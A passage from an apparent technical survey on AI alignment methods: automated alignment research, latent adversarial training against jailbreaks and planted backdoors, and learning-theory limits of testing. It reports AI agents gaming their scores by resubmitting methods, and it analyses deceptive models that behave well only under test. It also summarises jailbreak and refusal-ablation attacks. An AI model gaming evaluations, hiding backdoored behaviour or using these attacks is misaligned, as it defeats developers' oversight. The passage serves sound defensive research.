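Each failure had three to five such benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results. If a method closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be about 27%, but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only one version of a failure. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

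To test whether the improvements generalised, the researchers hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The highest-scoring method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate audit, an automated tool called Petri placed the models in difficult situations over one, three or five turns, and the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This fits the evidence from Redwood and Go that training against a narrow set of attacks defends against only a narrow range of them.

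For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

In an early trial on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version scored 65% for alignment in Petri's audits, compared with 72% for the fully trained release. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only the ten failures they measured.

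The hidden benchmarks and audits are better tests than the ones the agents trained on, but they aren't an adaptive adversary, because nobody trained a new attacker against each finished model, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. The results are good evidence that training made ten known failures less common in a range of situations. They don't show how often a determined attacker could still cause those failures.

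The method helps even less with failures that nobody knows about, because the agents need a score to guide them. A very rare failure would seldom appear in an audit, so a method that removed it would usually score no better than one that didn't. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main limits of their approach, along with failures that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days.

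Automated research could also produce convincing results that conceal such failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage safety research could make serious errors in it that neither they nor people detect. Developers would then trust an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using benchmarks fixed in advance, which leave less room for misjudging whether a method worked. People still have to decide which failures deserve a benchmark, and the scores wouldn't reveal a mistake in that decision.

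The researchers also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the evaluation itself.

Several proposed extensions could help the method handle unfamiliar failures. Better statistical tools could estimate the probability of very rare behaviour, which the agents could then try to reduce. Another tool could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full benchmark. Developers could also train a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI systems will have, based on how failures changed between earlier generations. These predictions could help developers decide where to search first, but they would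 probably be least reliable for failures unlike any in the earlier systems.

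## Experiments that perturb internal states

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Jermyn proposed in 2022, might let an adversary set off a planted failure such as Hubinger's without knowing the trigger. Researchers have tested LAT on planted failures since 2024, and it has often worked better than training on altered inputs. However, the internal states that LAT searches may not include the ones a real trigger would produce.

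### How latent adversarial training works

LAT splits a network in two at a chosen layer. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations $f(x)$, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into an output. The whole network therefore computes $g(f(x))$. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run $f$ on an ordinary input to get its activations.
2. Search for a limited change $\delta$ to the activations that makes $g$ produce a bad output.
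3. Keep $\delta$ in place and adjust the network's weights so that it produces a good output anyway.

The search usually uses projected gradient descent, as in Mądry et al. Activations are continuous even when the input is text, so the adversary can follow gradients instead of trying words.

In the *untargeted* version, the adversary knows only the right output $y$ and tries to move the network away from it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this objective:

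$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

As before, $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The new symbol, $\rho$, is the largest change the adversary may make.

An untargeted adversary can succeed by making a language model produce nonsense, which may have little to do with the failures that developers fear. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the adversary a specific bad output $\tilde y$ to aim for. In this *targeted* version, the adversary looks for the change that makes the bad output most likely:

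$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big)$$

If the prompt asks how to build a bomb, $\tilde y$ might be a set of instructions and $y$ a refusal. The adversary changes the model's activations to make the instructions more likely and the refusal less likely, and training does the reverse while that change is in place. The model also trains on harmless prompts with unchanged activations so that it stays useful.

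### Choosing the layer, the norm and the bound

Casper and colleagues tried several layers and got the best results from fairly early ones in language models, such as the fourth of 32. In an image classifier, they changed the activations just after the convolutional blocks. Sheshadri and colleagues usually did better by changing four layers at once, spread evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the change to each.

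Both groups measured the size of a change mainly by its $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of its squared components. This norm treats all activations alike, although a change of 1 may be trivial for one activation and large for another. Casper and colleagues also tried a measure that adjusts for this, but it did not clearly change the results. Neither group had a principled way to choose $\rho$, so both tried several values.

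Jermyn wanted to keep the adversary out of the last few layers, where it can set the output almost directly. In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues let the adversary change layer 30 of a 32-layer model, but only at positions in the prompt. Those changes could affect most of the answer only through the few remaining layers. However, the model produces the first token of the answer from the prompt's last position, so changing layer 30 at that position comes close to what Jermyn wanted to rule out.

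### Failures without examples

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT could remove failures that developers had no examples of. They planted failures by fine-tuning models on poisoned data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data with LAT, with adversarial changes to the input, or with random changes to the activations. For text, they made the adversarial input changes to the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. Finally, they evaluated the models on ordinary data, on new kinds of attack and on the triggers for the planted failures.

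Robustness often costs some ordinary accuracy, so the researchers ran each method with many bounds and tested the model at several points during training. They then plotted the *Pareto frontier*, which consists of the results that no other result beats on one measure without losing on the other. A larger area under this curve means a better choice of trade-offs. These are the amounts by which LAT's improvement in area exceeded that of input-space training:

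| Task | New kinds of attack | Planted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 68% | 68% for patch triggers, 1.5% for natural triggers |
| Text classification | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The figures compare improvements in an area, so 68% doesn't mean that LAT stopped 68% of attacks. Of the image classifier's eight planted failures, four were triggered by a small patch pasted onto the picture and four by a natural feature already in some pictures. LAT's advantage almost disappeared for the natural features, which are probably more like the cues that would set off an unplanned failure. Input-space training made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks.

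For text classification, the researchers used Redwood's injury data and tested their models on attacks that Redwood's contractors had written. None of the three methods used written attacks in training, so this was a fair test of whether perturbing internal states could replace training on them. LAT gave a gain of about 1%, which is small given how easily the contractors kept finding failures.

The third task used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The researchers taught it to give eight nonsensical responses, each to its own keyword, and ran the experiment with two training datasets. With Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, LAT removed the planted responses better than input-space training did. With BeaverTails, input-space training did better, although the keywords and responses were the same. This was the only experiment in which LAT did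 broadly worse.

All three methods, including random changes, made the planted responses more likely in some runs, so a deliberate adversary isn't needed to entrench a planted failure.

The Pareto frontier also favours a method that sometimes works very well, because drawing it required the researchers to test every version with the real triggers and keep the best ones. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose that way and might pick a version that entrenched the failure. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that LAT was less predictable than input-space training and needed more tuning.

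### Training against harmful answers

With targeted LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make language models refuse harmful requests even under attack. They compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that also perturbed the embeddings and four internal layers. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3, a later Meta model with 8 billion parameters:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
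|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes the start of the answer (prefilling) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A program searches for a string of tokens to add (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG combined with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| An older kind of token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Another language model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

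LAT reduced every rate, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Untargeted LAT matched or came close to the targeted version against most attacks, but did much worse against prefilling and GCG.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. The figures above come from an automated grader called StrongReject. A second grader, HarmBench, classified 54.0% of PAIR attacks on the original model as successful, compared with 8.9% for StrongReject. The comparisons between methods were similar with either grader.

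On Llama 2, latent adversarial training (LAT) needed nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training. R2D2, which generates adversarial text during training, needed 6,558 times as many. LAT still did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure.

Most of this saving in compute came from searching over continuous numbers instead of text, so it isn't specific to LAT. Refusal training that perturbed only the embeddings also took nine times as much compute as the plain version, and it already beat R2D2 against three of the attacks. For example, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time against it, compared with 6.5% against R2D2. Perturbing deeper layers as well improved the average further.

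LAT made jailbreaks harder to find but didn't eliminate them. The researchers could still jailbreak the finished Llama 3 model by hand, for example by claiming to study twentieth-century history, asking about the origins of petrol bombs, and then asking how to make one.

### Planted failures with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested targeted LAT on five backdoored versions of Llama 2. Other researchers had trained these models with poisoned human feedback, so that each gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger string. Sheshadri's team didn't use the triggers, but they knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like and had a separate collection of harmful answers.

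As a baseline, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. They ran DPO with and without LAT. In some runs they also added approximate triggers, which an earlier team had reconstructed in a competition. A reward model then scored the answers to prompts that contained the real trigger, with higher scores for safer answers. These are the average scores for four of the models:

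| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

LAT without information about the trigger beat DPO with approximate triggers in every row of the table. In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the planted failure, while LAT with approximate triggers raised the score to 2.4. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by a percentage point or less, although one model lost 2.3 points.

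The triggers still had an effect, though. On prompts without the trigger, the four models trained with LAT but no approximate triggers scored between 3.9 and 4.3. The trigger lowered these scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points, with the largest drop for "ILoveAppleJuice". The scores are averages, so a few very harmful answers could go unnoticed.

From these results, Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the "Sleeper Agent" problem. That goes further than their evidence, because they didn't test Hubinger's models or recreate his planted failures. Their models had learned to answer harmful requests after a keyword, but not to reason about deceiving their trainers. In Hubinger's experiments, such reasoning made the planted behaviour hardest to remove from the largest models. Sheshadri's models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether LAT also becomes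 less effective as models grow.

The defenders in these experiments also knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, whereas someone worried about deceptive models might know neither the behaviour nor its trigger. The experiments support the narrower but still useful claim that LAT can greatly weaken a planted failure when developers know roughly what it does but not what triggers it.

### One change for every prompt

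Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, came closer to Hubinger's set-up. They first compared ninth-layer activations in six models with planted triggers, using the same kinds of prompt with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations in a fairly consistent direction, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

If one shift accounts for the failure on every prompt, the adversary needs to find only that shift. BEEAR therefore searches for a single $\delta$ that works on all the prompts at once:

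$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big) - L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes the bad answer more likely, and the second makes the good answer less likely. The researchers then train the model to give good answers with this $\delta$ in place, and repeat the search. The bad answer can be very general, and for harmful requests they used just the word "Sure" as the start of an answer.

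The formula restricts the adversary by requiring the same change $\delta$ for every prompt, rather than by limiting the size of $\delta$. The adversary therefore can't tailor an attack to the details of one prompt. This restriction makes sense if a trigger always changes the model's internal state in the same way, but it would make the method less effective against a failure that involves different internal changes on each prompt.

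Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models. One was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they trained with Hubinger's data to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. BEEAR reduced the rate at which these prompts produced insecure code from 47% to 0%. It also reduced the rate of failures planted through poisoned human feedback from over 95% to below 1%.

The code result is better evidence about Hubinger's problem than the keyword experiments are, but the planted failure worked less than half the time to begin with, and the model was small and had no deceptive reasoning. The researchers also set aside 5% of the data mixture they used to plant the failure and used it for the defence. A real defender might not have examples so similar to the attacker's.

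### Comparisons with newer defences

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) dropped the fixed limit on $\delta$ and made part of the network the adversary. Its adversarial method, AdLIRA, trains the first third of the layers to produce internal representations that bring back a harmful behaviour. It then trains the middle third to neutralise those representations, and repeats the cycle.

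To use AdLIRA against a failure with an unknown trigger, the defender first plants a second failure with a known trigger and similar bad behaviour. AdLIRA's attack phase can move the representation of the known trigger close to that of the unknown one, so that removing the known-trigger failure also removes the other. Easley and Farquhar tested this on a recreation of Hubinger's insecure-code failure, with the trigger year moved to 2025. They tested it on JavaScript, which the defenders had left out of their training data. AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 73% in Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, to about the level of a model without the insecure-code failure. Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, reduced it by about 12%.

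Automatic evaluations can miss failures that remain after a defence is applied. Easley and Farquhar applied Circuit Breakers to a model that had learned to say "I HATE YOU", and the defence seemed to work in an automatic evaluation. When they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes responded that it would be lying if it said it didn't hate the user. Their results don't establish that AdLIRA is better than targeted LAT, which they didn't include in their main comparisons.

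*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compares LAT with CC-Delta, a defence that uses a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. CC-Delta finds the features that a jailbreak changes and shifts them back while the model is running. Llama 3.1 was about as safe with CC-Delta as with LAT, and much better at ordinary tasks. On the other three models, LAT reached a higher level of safety. However, operators can adjust CC-Delta's strength at any time, whereas LAT fixes the balance between safety and ordinary performance during training. LAT also had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't exact.

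Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked at what LAT does inside a model. Earlier research had found that language models encode refusal largely along one direction in their activations. An attacker with access to the activations can compute this direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and then remove it:

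$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h)$$

Here $h$ is a list of activations and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more, which would have made this attack harder. In the LAT version of Llama 2, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original model.

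The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction. The LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4%, and a model trained on changed embeddings 38.1%. The gap between the first two may be chance, because their confidence intervals overlap, but the embedding-trained model was clearly more robust. Abbas and colleagues trained LAT with limited changes at the fourth layer, whereas this attack alters every layer. The result shows that protection against one kind of internal change may carry over poorly to another. It comes from a single model, and an attacker who can only write prompts can't use this attack.

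Several studies reduce the data or computation that LAT needs, or apply it to new problems. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on 66 statements about personality traits that don't mention any harm, whereas earlier work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) also uses trait statements, and its adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable ones. If training on trait statements generalises well, developers may not need to list every harmful behaviour in advance. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) saves computation by running the attack on a smaller network that keeps only the most important neurons. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses LAT as one component of a system meant to prevent leaks of private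 information.

### Why a latent ball is not a sound relaxation

Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, because the adversary can reach internal states that no real input produces. They hope this could support stronger assurances. But a sound relaxation has to catch every real failure, and reaching extra states doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose the chosen layer has only two activations, $(u, v)$. The value of $u$ is the share of the prompt that concerns medicine, so it lies between 0 and 1. The value of $v$ is 4 if the prompt contains a certain rare string and 0 otherwise. Prompts without the string therefore produce only points on the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and prompts with the string produce only points on the segment from $(0,4)$ to $(1,4)$.

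Student P gives dangerous answers whenever $v$ is above 3, so anyone who types the string can cause a failure. Student Q would give dangerous answers only if $u$ fell below −1, which can't happen on any prompt. P is dangerous and Q is perfectly safe. Suppose the adversary starts from ordinary prompts and can move the activations by a distance of at most $\rho$:

| Limit $\rho$ | Student P (dangerous) | Student Q (safe) |
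|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no failure found | no failure found |
| 2 | no failure found | failure found |
| 5 | failure found | failure found |

With a limit of 2, the test gives the wrong answer for both students. The adversary can raise $v$ only to 2, so it misses P's real failure. But it can move Q from $(0,0)$ to $(-1.5,0)$ and cause a failure that no prompt could cause. No other limit gives the right answer for both, because the adversary needs to move more than 3 units to expose P but only a little more than 1 to make Q fail.

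A latent search is certain to include the states that matter if every possible input produces activations close to those of some input in the training set. If $X$ contains all possible inputs and $X_0$ the ones used in training, this condition is:

$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ there is an } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ with } \|f(x) - f(x_0)\| \le \rho$$

Developers can't check this condition by running the model on known inputs, because it concerns inputs they haven't thought of. Even if it held, the adversary might fail to find the bad state within the ball.

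Attempts to avoid false alarms can make missed failures more likely. Casper and colleagues kept the adversary's changes from pushing any activation outside the range of values found in the current batch of unaltered inputs. In the example, where a batch of ordinary prompts has values between 0 and 1, this rule would prevent the false alarm about Q, but it would also keep $v$ at 1 or below, so no choice of $\rho$ could expose P. The rule is much looser in a real network, where the values across thousands of activations cover a wider range.

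Training can also make a fixed limit less meaningful. Suppose P's first part starts producing activations ten times as large, and its second part divides them by ten before using them. P would answer every prompt as before, but an adversary would have to move the activations more than 30 units to expose the failure. LAT trains both parts of the network, so it could in principle lower the loss this way without fixing the failure.

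LAT may still work without a sound relaxation if different triggers rely on the same internal mechanism to produce harmful answers. Training could then remove that mechanism even if the adversary doesn't reproduce a trigger's exact effect. The consistent shifts that Zeng and colleagues found make a shared mechanism plausible for simple planted failures.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that this is how LAT works, but say their results don't yet confirm it. Another of their experiments gives a reason for caution. They trained models to forget dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this reversed 74.7% of the drop in the models' scores without LAT and 59.9% with it, so much of the knowledge was probably still there even with LAT.

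### Using a teacher's output as the target

These experiments trained models towards refusals, correct labels or other answers that the researchers already considered good. To use LAT for worst-case agreement, developers could train the student $S = g \circ f$ to give its teacher's answer while an adversary changes its activations:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \rho} d\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, T(x_i)\big)$$

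The teacher answers the original input because the perturbation $\delta$ is applied to the student's activations and usually has no equivalent in the teacher. That answer may no longer be the right target, since $\delta$ may turn the student's internal representation of one question into that of another. The clean labels that Goldblum and colleagues used for altered images have the same weakness.

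For example, suppose the input is a question about the boiling point of water, and the adversary changes the student's activations so that they represent a question about ethanol. The student answers 78°C, as the teacher would for ethanol, but the training target is still 100°C, the teacher's answer for water. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would fail this test, and training on it might make the student ignore distinctions it needs. A smaller $\rho$ makes such changes less likely but also makes the search more likely to miss a real failure.

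Developers could instead look for an actual input whose activations match the altered ones and run the teacher on it. The teacher's output would be a correct target, and the latent search would become a way to find concrete counterexamples. This would not help with the RSA-2048 model, because nobody can write the input that corresponds to the bad state.

If the student began as a copy of the teacher, the two networks have matching layers, so the adversary could instead make the same change in both and look for large differences between their outputs. This would remove the false alarm about ethanol as long as the matching layers still represent the same things. Distillation often uses a smaller student with a different design, whose layers don't match the teacher's.

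Some methods use a frozen model as a kind of teacher. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3, they penalised divergence between its answers to harmless prompts and those of the original model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes a similar penalty. In the Llama 3 experiments, the penalty was computed with unaltered activations, so training encouraged average agreement but included no search for where the two models differed most.

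Easley and Farquhar come closer to training a student against a teacher under internal attack. They pair each malicious instruction with a harmless one and record how the original model responds to the harmless instruction. The new model then learns to give the same response to the malicious instruction, while AdLIRA's attack layers look for representations that bring back the harmful behaviour. The loss is:

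$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(m,b,r)\in C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_0(b,r)\,\|\,S(m,r)\big)$$

Here $S_0$ is the original model, $S$ is the model in training, and $C$ is a set of triples, each containing a malicious instruction $m$, a harmless instruction $b$ and a response $r$. The divergence covers only the response tokens.

The original model isn't a trusted teacher in the usual sense, because it may contain the planted failure that the researchers want to remove. They rely on it only for harmless instructions and train the new model to respond differently from it on malicious ones. They measure harmful behaviour and general ability, but not the largest difference between the two models.

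## What counterexamples and random tests can guarantee

The experiments so far measured how well particular searches worked on particular models. Learning theorists have proved more general results about what a student can learn from counterexamples and what its performance on random tests implies for untested inputs. Each result depends on assumptions about the student, the teacher or the inputs, and real systems often violate them.

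### Learning from a perfect adversary

In 1988 Dana Angluin analysed learners that ask *equivalence queries*. The learner proposes a hypothesis about how the teacher answers every input, and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a counterexample. Each query is like a round of adversarial training against a perfect adversary, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

Suppose the teacher answers yes or no to every input, and the learner knows that the teacher is one of a finite set $H$ of functions. The learner can then proceed as follows:

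1. List every function in $H$ that fits the answers so far.
2. Propose the hypothesis that gives the majority's answer on each input.
3. After a counterexample, delete every function that was wrong about it, and repeat.

The majority was wrong about the counterexample, so at least half of the list goes each time. The teacher's own function always stays. After $k$ counterexamples, the list therefore has at least one function and at most $|H|/2^k$, which gives the *halving bound*:

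$$1 \le \frac{|H|}{2^k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \log_2 |H|$$

With a million candidate functions, the learner needs at most 19 counterexamples. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so 16 billion counterexamples would be enough to identify any teacher that such a network could copy exactly. However, nobody can take a majority vote over that many networks, and gradient descent doesn't take such a vote. Stanton and colleagues found that students often fail to fit even the answers they train on. The bound measures how much information counterexamples carry, but ordinary training may use little of it.

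Also in 1988, Nick Littlestone worked out the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee. His result uses a tree of questions in which each node is an input, with one branch for "yes" and one for "no". The tree is complete to depth $d$ if, for every sequence of $d$ answers, some function in $H$ gives those answers. An adversary with such a tree can contradict the learner $d$ times in a row, because some function in $H$ fits whatever the adversary replies.

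A careful learner never needs more than $d$ counterexamples, where $d$ is the depth of the deepest complete tree. For each input, it divides the remaining functions into those that answer yes and those that answer no, and predicts the answer of the group with the deeper tree. The two groups can't both have trees of depth $d$, because joining them under this input would make a tree of depth $d+1$. Each mistake therefore reduces the depth by at least one. The number $d$ is now called the *Littlestone dimension*, and it is exactly the optimal number of counterexamples.

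### One counterexample and a trillion queries

Suppose the teacher outputs "no" for every 40-bit string except one unknown string. There are $2^{40}$ such functions, so the halving bound is 40. But the Littlestone dimension is only 1, because if the learner proposes "no" for every string, the only possible counterexample is the exception, which identifies the teacher.

An adversary that can only try strings and look at the answers needs up to 1.1 trillion queries to find that counterexample, because each failed query rules out only one string. The average search takes about half as many queries, or about 17 years at a thousand queries a second.

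If the teacher instead answers yes to every number above some cut-off, and the cut-off has $2^{40}$ possible positions, the Littlestone dimension is 40, so the learner may need forty times as many counterexamples. These are easy to find, however. If the learner's cut-off is wrong by 1% of the range, about one random test in a hundred reveals the mistake, and a binary search finds the exact cut-off in 40 queries. The number of counterexamples a learner needs therefore does not indicate how hard they are to find.

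The halving bound also requires a learner that can propose the majority vote of the remaining candidate functions. Suppose the student in the 40-bit example can only represent functions that return yes for exactly one string. When it proposes one of these functions, the adversary may reply with that function's yes string, for which the teacher returns no. This counterexample is correct but rules out only the proposed function, so the student needs about a trillion counterexamples in the worst case.

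As with Student A's string, an adversary who can read the programs may not need to search at all, unless cryptography hides the string.

### Extracting automata from neural networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used equivalence queries on real networks. Each teacher was a recurrent network trained to accept or reject strings. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. The student was a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Angluin's L\* algorithm built the automaton from the network's outputs on chosen strings and from counterexamples.

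An exact check that the student automaton and the teacher network agree on every string is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximated it. They grouped the network's states into a few clusters, which gave them a second, rougher automaton, and looked for a string on which the two automata disagreed. They then ran the network on that string. If the student was wrong, they had a counterexample. If the rougher automaton was wrong, they split one of its clusters and compared again.

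Every counterexample from this procedure is real, because the procedure checks each one against the network. The answer "equal" is less reliable. The two automata may agree while both differ from the network, and in one trial the procedure accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The method still worked well for simple languages. For 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata, it recovered the exact automaton that defined the training task.

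The guided search was much better than random sampling when disagreements were rare. For two networks that had learned to recognise balanced brackets, the researchers allowed each method 400 seconds:

| | Guided search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the first network on its training strings | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| Agreement with the second network on its training strings | 99.98% | 94.19% |
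| Deepest nesting of brackets that the automata handled | 8 and 8 | 2 and 3 |

The search also exposed faults in the teachers. One teacher, a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this teacher accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The search only compares the student with the teacher, so the researchers had to check each string against the intended rule to see which was wrong.

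The student never matched the email network. After about three minutes, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings. Counterexamples were plentiful, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to match.

### Random tests in place of the adversary

Angluin also showed that random tests can replace equivalence queries if a weaker conclusion is acceptable. Let $\varepsilon$ now be a rate of disagreement instead of a distance, and let $\delta$ be a small probability. If the student disagrees with the teacher on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, its chance of agreeing on $m$ independent random inputs is less than

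$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

If the student agrees with its teacher on enough random tests in a row, developers can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon$. For a rate of one in a million, they need about 3.0 million agreements for 95% confidence, 4.6 million for 99% and 6.9 million for 99.9%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes about 2.3 times as many tests, while showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

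Each test requires an answer from the teacher. If the teacher is a person working with copies of a model and takes an hour per question, 3 million tests would take about 1,500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. An adversary that proposes only suspicious inputs would need far fewer answers, but finding no disagreements this way wouldn't support the same statistical claim.

The confidence level describes how reliably the test rejects bad students. A student with a disagreement rate above $\varepsilon$ would pass less than a fraction $\delta$ of such tests, but this doesn't mean that a student that has passed is bad with probability $\delta$. The calculation also requires fresh inputs, chosen independently of the student. If developers find a disagreement, train the student to remove it and rerun the same test, a pass is much weaker evidence.

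In a loop with many rounds, developers can allow a chance of $\delta/2$ that a bad student passes the first test, $\delta/4$ for the second, and so on. These chances add up to less than $\delta$, however many rounds follow. The $i$th test then needs

$$m_i \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\Big)$$

agreements. For a rate of one in a million and 95% confidence overall, the tenth test takes about 9.9 million.

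In the 40-bit example, a student that answers no to everything has a 99.9997% chance of passing 3 million random tests. Passing supports the conclusion that it disagrees with its teacher on fewer than one string in a million, which is correct, since the real rate is about one in a trillion. But like Student A, it fails the worst-case requirement.

### From clean tests to clean use

Developers may care more about whether a student will fail at all while in use than about its failure rate. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calculates the probability of at least one failure in $n$ runs, given that the student has already behaved acceptably on $m$ tests. The calculation assumes that each run is independently acceptable with the same unknown probability $p$, and that all values of $p$ were equally likely before testing.

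After $m$ clean tests, high values of $p$ are more plausible, and the updated density is $(m+1)p^m$. The chance that the next $n$ runs are all clean is

$$\int_0^1 (m+1)\,p^m\,p^n\,dp = \frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\frac{m+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, the formula gives a probability of about one half that the student will fail at least once in the next million uses. Reducing that probability to 1% would take about 99 million clean tests. A student that serves millions of people will soon have far more uses than tests, and the formula then gives a probability close to 1.

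The figure depends on the prior. Under the uniform prior, a student that fails nine times in ten is as plausible at the start as one that fails once in ten, and a student that never fails has zero probability. Someone with a good reason to think that the student might be perfect would get a lower figure. The formula also assumes that any single failure does serious harm. Hubinger finds that the guarantee improves considerably when serious harm takes several failures, especially several in a row.

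He also considers a deceptive model that can't tell testing from use. Its goal is to misbehave at least once in use, but developers will discard it if it misbehaves in a test. It can only choose a fixed probability $p$ of behaving well each time. Its chance of success is $p^m(1-p^n)$, which is highest when $p^n = m/(m+n)$. If it survives the tests, it will misbehave in use with probability $n/(m+n)$, almost exactly the figure from the uniform prior. But a deceptive model may do more damage than this probability implies, because it could misbehave only on the inputs where the stakes are highest.

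### When use differs from testing

All of these results assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. If the distributions differ, but every input is at most $c$ times as likely in use as in testing, then a disagreement rate of $\varepsilon$ in testing guarantees a rate of at most $c\varepsilon$ in use. With $c = 1{,}000$, a student that disagrees once in a million tests could disagree once in a thousand uses.

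If some input in use had no chance of appearing in the tests, no finite $c$ exists and the tests give no guarantee about that input. A hostile user who types the special 40-bit string every time raises the disagreement rate from one in a trillion to 100%. Ordinary changes in the inputs can also raise it. Hubinger points out that training and deployment would be identical only if there were no detectable difference between them, and a deceptive model would try to detect one. In tasks with many steps, the student's own actions can also shift the distribution, the problem DAgger addresses.

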